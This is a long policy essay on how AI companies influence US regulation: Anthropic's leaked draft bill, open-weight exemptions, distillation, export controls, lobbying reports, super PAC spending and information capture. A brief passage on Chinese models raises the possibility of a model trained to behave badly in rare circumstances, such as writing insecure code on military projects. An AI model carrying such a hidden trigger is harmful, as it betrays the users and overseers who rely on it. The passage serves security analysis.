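Anthropic soon said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In December, Amodei conceded that the text's preemption provisions had been too broad and that the company should not have presented it as an apparently complete bill, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

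The draft is more useful evidence than either man's speeches. Anthropic had said publicly in June that Congress should preempt only the specific functions covered by a rigorous federal regime, but the text it gave lawmakers went further than its chief executive was later willing to defend. This might have been careless drafting or an opening bid in a negotiation. Anyone can now compare the draft with future bills, and if an unusual phrase from it turns up in a committee's text, the company's influence on that clause will be much easier to show.

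#### Liability as an alternative

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In a September interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears about AI were overblown and becoming a "panic".

One advantage of liability is that a careful start-up owes nothing until something goes wrong. A serious weakness is that a company can be liable for far more than it owns. If a start-up worth $50 million caused $5 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most about 1% of their losses from its assets, and the threat of a lawsuit would be too small to make it take enough care. Liability could also be harder on open-weight developers than Anthropic's testing rules would be, if courts held them responsible for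 modified copies. Amodei wants both regulation and fault-based liability. That combination would cost companies more than either alone, so it is odd to lobby for it unless he expects rivals to suffer more or believes it is necessary.

### The antitrust suit

Competitors that agree to sell less, or to improve their products more slowly, may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Sacks told the companies to slow down without anyone's permission. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, observed that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but that the House was about to vote on a bill about electricity costs instead.

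On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of development, the Associated Press reported. Under their theory of harm, customers pay the same price for less if all four competitors delay better products.

The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. Each executive might have reached the same view independently or copied the others. Private messages in which they agreed on a release schedule would be much stronger evidence. Sacks's advice therefore carries some legal risk if the companies follow it together, though each company can safely slow down on its own.

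Companies can generally ask Congress to require a slowdown without violating antitrust law, even if they act together and hope to hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court set out this rule in 1961 in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*, in which truckers claimed that railroads had conspired to win laws that would damage the trucking business. The rule protects an important freedom, but it means that antitrust law cannot do much about regulatory capture. The same four companies that could be liable for a private pact to delay their models could lawfully lobby for a statute with the same effect. A victory for the subscribers would show only that the companies had colluded, and a defeat would not show that any law Congress later enacted was free of capture.

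### Lobbying for an open-weight exemption

Open-weight developers and the companies that profit from them also lobby. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but later signed, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the letter's claim that open models necessarily make AI safer.

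The signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so free models increase its potential market. Investors in start-ups benefit if those companies can build on a free model instead of paying OpenAI. The charge of self-interest therefore applies to the letter as much as to Anthropic's refusal to sign it. This does not make the letter wrong. Open models do let a hospital keep its patients' records on its own computers, and they let researchers examine how a model works.

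European legislators have already granted an exemption of this kind. In late 2023 the French start-up Mistral, known for its open-weight models, campaigned against strict rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The final Act spared open-source models some documentation duties unless they posed a "systemic risk". A few months after negotiators settled the main terms, Mistral released its most capable model without its weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. The exemption may still be good policy, since it applies to anyone who publishes a model openly. But the episode shows that a company can argue for open models without committing to release its own.

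A badly designed exemption could also be dangerous. Suppose two companies build equally capable models that could each help an amateur break into a power company's network. One keeps its model on its own servers and must test it before release. The other publishes its model's weights and, under a blanket exemption for open-weight models, doesn't have to test it. The law would then require testing only for the model that its developer could still shut off. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and customize.

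A narrower exemption would excuse open-weight developers only from the duties they cannot perform, such as monitoring and withdrawing released models. They would still have to test powerful models before release, perhaps more thoroughly than closed developers, because they cannot correct a mistake afterwards. If an open-weight company opposed even the testing requirement, it would probably be because of the test's cost or result, not because it couldn't comply.

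### Chinese models, distillation and chips

The July letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered responses including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. American developers of closed models would gain from almost any restriction on such a rival, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition.

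The security case for restricting a foreign model depends on how people use it. If an American types medical questions into an app run from China, the questions and answers pass through Chinese servers, and the Chinese government may be able to obtain them. That danger disappears if a clinic downloads the weights and runs them on a computer with no internet connection, but the developer could still have trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, for instance by writing insecure code when used on a military project. This risk is a good reason to keep an untested model out of the Pentagon, but a poor reason to stop a bakery from using one to plan its deliveries.

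A ban on business use of Chinese models would also fail to stop the people most likely to misuse them. Amodei argued that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A criminal gang could still download a Chinese model, while a law-abiding company would have to buy an American one. The ban would therefore bring American developers more customers while adding little to public security.

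#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer might send ten million questions to a rival's model and train its own to produce similar answers. This can cost far less than developing the same abilities independently. Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", and the subject reached Congress in an October 2026 bill.

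Some reasons for such a law concern security. A copy may have the original model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and a Chinese laboratory can use distillation to make up for a shortage of chips. Other reasons are commercial. A company that spent billions on a model does not want a competitor to imitate it for a few million. That investment may also deserve legal protection, as inventions do, but Congress should then weigh the protection as a question of competition.

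The way a distillation bill defines the banned conduct shows whether it serves security or restricts competition. A clause aimed at security might cover people who use thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities in hacking or biology. A clause that covered any training on a rival's outputs would also apply to an American start-up that paid for 50,000 answers and used them to build a program for sorting customer complaints. AI companies commonly forbid customers to use their outputs to develop competing models. If Congress made it a federal offence to break such a contract, it would be enforcing a private ban on competition that would hurt the start-up as much as a laboratory in Beijing.

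#### Export controls

Amodei also wants tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports: the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security proposals. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, and it might also pay less for chips if Nvidia could sell fewer abroad. Nvidia would lose sales. Parekh says Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been on opposite sides over China and open models all year. Since each man's advice matches his company's interests, neither is a good independent source on national security.

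The Commerce Department imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was then a small company with no product on sale. The policy therefore began before the AI companies had much money or influence, so it is hard to credit them with it. They may still have affected later changes, such as which chips the rules cover, but that would have to be shown for each change.

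### Telling protection from protectionism

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same hacking and biology tests to a Chinese open-weight model, an American open-weight model and a closed American one. If all three posed the same danger and a bill restricted only the Chinese one, the bill's sponsors would need another security reason, such as evidence that the model contained hidden instructions or sent data to China. Such evidence would justify the different treatment even if American companies profited from it.

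Independent advice from before the lobbying began would also help, such as a warning from intelligence officials or from scientists with no financial interest in the restriction.

After a law restricting AI models took effect, researchers could measure safety and competition by comparing American businesses with similar ones in an allied country that still allowed those models. If prices for AI services rose 20% more in the United States, several small developers closed, and attacks using the restricted models remained as common as before, supporters would have trouble defending the law on security grounds. If attacks fell sharply and new developers kept entering the market, the charge of protectionism would look weak. The comparison would be imperfect because criminals operate across borders and prices change for other reasons.

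Before a vote, Congress could test why a company supports a bill by offering amendments that keep the safety benefit and remove the commercial one. It could pay for start-ups' evaluations, let businesses run Chinese models offline, or limit a distillation offence to dangerous abilities. A company that cared mainly about safety should accept such changes or explain how they would make people less safe. If it fought to keep its rivals' costs high with no benefit to the public, that would be good evidence that it wanted the commercial benefit.

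## How to trace lobbying, election money and hiring

Only Congress can test a company's motives by offering amendments. Everyone else has to rely mainly on public records of what companies spent, whom they hired and what they asked for. These records often show that a company tried to influence a bill, but seldom that it succeeded. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so a request cannot force a sponsor's office to release its emails with lobbyists. The act does cover executive agencies, and a request to the Commerce Department might turn up a company's comments on a bill the department was reviewing.

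### Lobbying reports

Companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm must register if a client pays it more than $3,500 a quarter, according to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists, the issues they worked on and a total dollar amount. The statute, as published by FindLaw, also requires reports to name the chambers and agencies contacted and, where practicable, to list bill numbers. The Clerk of the House tells filers that bill numbers alone are not enough.

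A lobbying report need not disclose whether the client supports a bill or what wording it wants. Two AI companies that list the FRONTIER Act could file reports that look identical even if one wants stricter audits and the other wants none. According to the law firm Skadden, reports also omit the names of the officials contacted and any issue that only non-lobbyist employees worked on. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if they spend at least 20% of their working time lobbying over three months, so a chief executive who spends one afternoon persuading a committee chair would not normally be listed.

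Most companies can also leave out what they spend on state lobbying and on "grassroots" campaigns, such as advertisements urging people to call their senators. They must include this spending only if they choose to report under the tax-law definition of lobbying, according to *New Joint Congressional Guidance Applies to Upcoming July 2009 Lobbying Disclosures* (2009).

GAO estimated that 97% of lobbyists with new registrations in 2023 and 2024 filed the required first report. But GAO notes that the law does not require lobbyists to keep documents supporting what they disclose.

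Most of the figures below for April to June 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Amazon's figure comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million |
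| Microsoft | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic's spending is lower but growing faster. The company began lobbying in 2024 and spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

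Published lobbying totals for the same companies can differ a lot. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason is double counting, since a company's own report should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income.

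The totals also cover everything a company lobbied on. Meta has interests in child safety, privacy, trade and tax as well as AI, and its report doesn't divide the money among them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts almost $130 million of AI-related lobbying in 2025, but any such figure depends on how the analyst treats reports that mention AI alongside other subjects.

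Lobbying reports don't have to include proposed text, so claims about who tried to change a bill's wording need other evidence. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, alleges that Meta tried to insert a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims over children's safety and privacy. If true, that would be a serious example of attempted capture. But Issue One does not reproduce the clause or identify who received it, and Meta's lobbying reports could not confirm the allegation.

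### Comparing a bill with a company's draft

A reader who wants to know whether a company shaped a clause can compare the clause with what the company wrote. Useful material includes published proposals, letters to committees and leaked drafts, such as the one Anthropic circulated in 2026. It helps to collect every version of the bill too, because a phrase that was there before the company proposed it can't have come from that proposal. A rough measure of similarity is:

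*overlap = five-word runs found in both texts ÷ five-word runs in the company's clause*

A company's 60-word clause contains 56 runs of five consecutive words. If 42 of them also appear in the bill, the overlap is 75%. That could mean the committee copied the company, so the next step is to compare the clause with older laws. If it shares 70% of its runs with a California statute passed a year earlier, the company and the committee may both have copied that statute.

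Many false matches come from standard legal language. Thousands of bills contain some version of "nothing in this section shall be construed", and drafters often reuse definitions from existing statutes. An unusual phrase is better evidence, and a shared mistake is stronger still. If a bill referred to a "section 9" that existed only in the company's draft, the error would be hard to explain except by copying. Comparing text also misses real influence, because Congress's professional drafters rewrite proposals in their own style, so a bill may contain exactly the rule a company wanted without any of the company's wording.

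*The Legislative Influence Detector* (Matthew Burgess and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool for finding copied passages in state bills. The tool uses a method that biologists developed to compare genetic and protein sequences, so it can recognise a passage even after someone has added or removed a few words. It found 14,137 matches between state bills and model bills written by interest groups, and 45,405 matches between bills from different states. The search covered far more state bills than model bills, so these counts don't show which kind of copying is more typical.

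*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, found more than 10,000 state bills in eight years that were almost entirely copied from model bills. More than 2,100 became law. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, focused on the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings companies and conservative state legislators together to write model laws. It found that legislators with fewer resources relied more on the council's bills. Better-staffed legislatures might therefore copy less, regardless of what lobbyists offered them.

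Similar text is much more convincing evidence of influence when someone can also show how it reached the legislature, as with Amazon's draft of Virginia's privacy law. In a federal example from banking, Eric Lipton and Ben Protess of The New York Times reviewed emails in 2013 about a House bill to loosen rules on derivatives, a kind of financial contract. More than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations, and two important paragraphs were almost word for word what Citigroup and other banks had prepared. Congress enacted a version of the bill in a spending law in December 2014. The emails show where much of the text came from, but not why members voted for it or whether it harmed the public.

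### Hiring and the revolving door

Companies also hire people who know the officials writing a bill. A former Senate aide might be valuable because they understand how legislation works or because they can get a senator on the phone. Hiring for expertise would be fairly harmless, but hiring for access could give a company a hearing that its opponents can't get.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these explanations by comparing the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator before and after that senator left office. A lobbyist still knows how the Senate works after a former boss leaves, but the connection loses much of its value. Revenue fell by an average of 24%, or about $120,000 a year for a lobbyist who had been bringing in $500,000. The drop was sudden and long-lasting, and revenue had not already been declining.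 The drop also appeared in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, which makes it less likely that clients had left for some other reason.

The study is strong evidence that clients pay for connections. It doesn't show what the connections achieve, because it measured fees, not effects on legislation. Clients may overestimate what a former aide can do, or the aide may use the access to give a senator accurate and useful information. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so most of it probably didn't depend on connections to a former boss.

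People have moved between AI companies and government in both directions. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before he became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, both went to Anthropic. Some executives advise the government without leaving their companies. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI.

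Moves between government and AI companies are easy to document but hard to interpret. Governments need people who understand AI, and many such people work for AI companies. A new official may have held the same opinions for years before the company hired them. Researchers can compare what the person said before, during and after the job, and check whether they worked on the clause in question. Senior executive branch officials file financial disclosures that list recent employers, and lobbyists must list senior government posts they have held in the past 20 years. A former official who becomes a company's policy director without registering as a lobbyist will not appear in the lobbying reports.

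### Who funds the AI super PACs

Companies cannot give their own money to candidates for Congress. They can give unlimited sums to super PACs, which may spend on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

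Two networks with opposing aims have drawn most of the attention. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), and Anthropic itself has given $40 million to the related nonprofit Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post).

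Anthropic says the nonprofit cannot spend the company's money on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the gift as restricted to policy education. The restriction may matter less than it seems. If a group planned to spend $10 million on education and $10 million on elections, a $10 million gift for education would let it spend all $20 million of its own money on elections.

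Meta has set up its own committees, including Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and promised them "tens of millions of dollars", according to Issue One (2025). The committees support state candidates friendly to the technology industry. A search of federal election records could therefore miss much of what Meta spends, even though state legislatures write most of the laws that a federal bill would preempt.

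Federal records show who gave to a super PAC and which candidates it spent money on, but they are less useful when money passes through intermediaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's finding that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If a record names only a new corporation, readers may not be able to tell who ultimately received the money or what they did for it.

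### The Bores race and the 2026 results

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. According to Sledge, $21.3 million of that was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act as a state assemblyman and was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Stan's figures add up to more than Sledge's total, perhaps because the two counts include different committees or dates.

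Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future got rid of a prominent opponent, but it may not have gained a vote in Congress. Bores thought the spending had made AI a bigger issue.

Both networks were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

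Some headlines about the November results combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports about $170 million from crypto super PACs and $79 million that AI super PACs spent across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest loss was the Ohio Senate race, where more than $64 million, all from the crypto industry, failed to stop Sherrod Brown. The table lists AI money in some of the closer races, using White's figures.

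| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, then $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |

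The South Carolina money came from super PACs linked to Leading the Future, and Stan gives a higher figure, $4.8 million. The money for Rogers, Collins and Hinson came from a separate conservative group, the Alliance for a Better Future. Public First paid for the campaign against Evans, so his defeat was a win for supporters of stronger AI rules. In North Carolina, Leading the Future helped Buckhout in her primary, and the Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, opposed her in November. AI companies and their executives funded both sides of the debate over regulation, so it would be misleading to call these races wins or losses for "the AI industry."

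### What wins and losses can show

Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs in close races lost, but Republicans also lost many close races that had nothing to do with AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped them in some races. *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026) looked at general election spending in races with a known winner. It found that all of the money spent by WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, supported the winning side, compared with 3% for SLF PAC, which supports Senate Republicans. Both groups spent roughly $300 million, so the difference was mostly due to party rather than how much each spent.

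High win rates can be equally misleading. The crypto super PAC Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are bound to win.

Those small sums may still matter, because a member of Congress in a safe seat will vote on AI bills for years and may be grateful for early support. Spending can also have an effect even if it doesn't decide an election. A representative considering whether to sponsor a strict AI bill might remember that Bores faced $8 million of hostile advertising and decide to work on highways instead, whether or not the advertising caused his loss. Election records wouldn't show that decision. Researchers could look for this effect by checking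 whether legislators withdrew from AI bills soon after a super PAC threatened them, while similar legislators it had ignored did not.

Election spending does not prove influence, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. If a super PAC supports 20 members who vote for preemption, and 18 of them favored preemption before receiving any help, the spending changed at most two members' positions. It might also have kept some of the other 18 in office who would otherwise have lost.

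There is better evidence that money helps donors get meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and described them to the other offices only as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet people identified as donors. Because of the random assignment, existing friendships with donors can't explain the difference. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes, and it involved individual donors, not super PACs.

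### One threshold traced from request to text

The safety-plan duty in the June 2026 draft is convenient to trace because it has the same $500 million revenue threshold as Anthropic's policy framework, published that month.

Anthropic's request is public, so that step is well documented. But the draft left out the company's alternative test based on research spending and set a compute threshold ten times as high as the company had requested.

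The next step to trace is contact with Congress. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers between April and June, and AI safety standards were among their subjects, according to Axios, so they may have discussed the threshold with the sponsors. The lobbying report would not name the members they met or the numbers they proposed. Election money doesn't show what the company asked the sponsors to write either. Anthropic made two $20 million gifts to Public First Action, the second in late July, after the draft was public.

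California's SB 53, signed earlier, in September 2025, also used $500 million in revenue to identify large developers. The June draft borrowed heavily from state laws, so its sponsors could have taken the figure from California without hearing from Anthropic.

On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have copied the $500 million revenue threshold in its 2026 framework from California's SB 53. The company supported the bill shortly before the legislature passed it, so it might have influenced the figure, but *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which it published in July 2025, had suggested a threshold of around $100 million. The second gap is that these documents don't show who first proposed $500 million, or whether Anthropic changed its mind in private before the law passed.

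Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million would not have helped Anthropic much, since its revenue is far above both figures. The change would have helped developers with revenues between the two, so their letters to California legislators from the summer of 2025 are the next records to look for.

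## How to trace influence over evidence and argument

A company that asks for a $500 million threshold usually leaves some record of the request. It can also influence a bill without requesting any wording, by supplying facts that legislators rely on or persuading them to see a problem in a particular way. Lobbying reports would not reveal this influence, and legislators might not notice it.

Information capture is influence gained by controlling or swamping the information that policymakers rely on. Dickinson thinks technology is especially prone to capture because companies know more than regulators, products change quickly, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

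### Swamping an agency

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how too much information can give one side control of a federal regulation. When an agency proposes a rule, anyone can send comments of any length, and the agency must consider all of them. Courts, by contrast, limit the length of legal briefs.

Suppose an agency proposes a rule on testing AI models, and a developer replies with 3,000 pages of technical objections. A consumer group has two analysts who can each study 50 pages a day, so they would need 30 working days to read it all. The group also struggles to convince donors that a dispute over sampling methods matters, so it drops out. The agency then hears only from the developer, which is also the only party likely to sue. Agency staff may concede some points just to finish the rule.

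Wagner argues that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist, and even if the developer only meant to be thorough. Carpenter and Moss would not count the unintended kind as capture, because their definition requires the industry to have acted deliberately.

Wagner's main evidence comes from a preliminary study of federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent more than 76% of the comments and took part in every rulemaking. Public-interest groups and state and local regulators together sent about 5% and took part in fewer than half of the rulemakings. The Environmental Protection Agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it between the proposed and final versions. These averages don't show how much each change mattered, or whether industry was right about some of them. The agency may also have proposed stricter rules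 than it wanted because it expected to compromise.

Congress has no legal duty to consider every letter it receives, and nobody can sue it for ignoring one. Wagner's theory therefore applies mainly to what happens after Congress passes a law. It is still relevant to a bill that leaves important decisions to an agency. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let an Under Secretary raise the thresholds for federal duties.

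### Who supplies evidence on AI rules

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is an agency's public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, then compared kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

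Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made more than half of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

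These results count against the view that public comments alone produce information capture. They are weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, which is about volume. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length, so their results don't reflect any advantage a company gains from writing more. They also excluded attached reports, which might contain much of the technical detail.

A count of citations also misses unpublished knowledge. If a developer tells an agency that a safety test takes its engineers 400 hours, it has cited nothing, but it may have supplied the only figure the agency has. The study also didn't measure whether the evidence changed any rule. An agency may quote a company's comment at length and still reject it. Tran and colleagues mention Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with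 no change to the binding text.

Companies can divide the work of commenting on a rule with their trade associations. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Anyone assessing a company's influence on a rule should therefore read both the company's comments and its trade association's.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Experts named it as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and companies' management of what officials know came up in nine. Only one expert mentioned information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory.

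Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of channels and asked which were most relevant. The counts therefore reflect which channels these experts thought mattered in early 2024, when most of them saw no capture yet, and don't measure how well each channel worked.

The experts described several ways companies set the agenda. Companies warn that regulation would help China win an AI race, or urge legislators to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. They also steer discussions towards engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the company knows the details better and can always produce more of them.

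A company can also set the agenda by acting first. In 2023, Anthropic published a voluntary policy for managing its models' risks, and California later required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators may have copied the companies because their approach worked, or because it was the only detailed one available. One expert worried that voluntary policies like Anthropic's "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, though Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

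#### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It found that industry witnesses promoted three assumptions, which senators then repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

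Senators sometimes left out the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses".

The belief that AI is inevitable could influence a bill more directly, by making some options seem pointless. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed a public letter calling for a pause, testified at that hearing, so the senators knew about the option, even if they did not take it seriously. And Altman, an industry witness, had asked them to create a licensing agency.

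It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Leach points out that Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of Nvidia both said the AI genie was out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony, and both may have been repeating a cliché.

Leach worked alone and gave representative examples without counting how often each assumption appeared. Eight of the 21 witnesses are listed as belonging only to the technology industry, and five more had current or past ties to it. Their presence doesn't show that they changed any senator's mind. Researchers could test whether they did by comparing attending senators' statements about AI before and after the hearings with those of similar senators who did not attend, over the same period. Even then, senators might have changed their minds because the witnesses were right.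 AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so a senator who expected large benefits was not necessarily misled.

#### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate influence, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They also found arguments used to justify industry influence in 49 of the articles, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is unnecessary red tape (15).

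The choice of articles limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from the months around four events: AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so a single rate for all 100 would depend heavily on how many came from each source. The Reuters articles also end in March 2025, before the Senate voted on the moratorium on state AI laws.

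The patterns were hard to identify consistently. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same patterns for only 21. For 35, they had no pattern in common. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

Many of the 249 instances in the study by Birhane and colleagues would not count as regulatory capture on their own. Two of the most common patterns were companies' disregard for existing laws and their self-serving interpretations of them. A company that breaks copyright law may harm the public without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show what caused any regulatory outcome. It is more useful as a guide to the arguments that companies and officials make. In eight articles, for example,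 Birhane and colleagues found governments adopting the industry's framing alongside arguments about competitiveness.

### Cultural capture

Officials can also absorb an industry's assumptions because of its leaders' status. Experts raised this form of cultural capture in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One said politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only people who build AI understand it.

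None of the experts suggested that American regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as scholars believe happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Cultural capture is also very hard to prove, because an official who agrees with a company may have found its argument convincing. Stronger evidence would be an official accepting a claim from a famous executive after rejecting the same claim, with the same evidence, from an unknown researcher.

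### Research funding

Companies can also influence the research that policymakers read. Academic capture came up in ten of Wei and colleagues' interviews. Technology companies fund laboratories and professorships and provide computing power that most universities can't afford. Birhane and colleagues report that some academics draw a company salary but publish under their university's name.

A company can influence research without asking for a particular result. It can fund the questions it would like answered, support researchers who already agree with it, or choose which of its own results to publish. Suppose a developer tests a safeguard ten times and it fails four times. If the developer publishes only three of the successful tests, everything it publishes is accurate, but readers see a failure rate of zero instead of 40%.

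Industry money does not make a finding wrong, and it does not always silence critics. Birhane and colleagues note that large technology companies sponsor the main academic conferences on the harms of AI, yet they published their own paper at one of these conferences, and Wei and colleagues published theirs at another. Other funders have interests too. The laboratory behind Birhane and colleagues' study receives grants from several foundations, which also choose what to support. The best check is to see whether researchers with different funders reach the same result.

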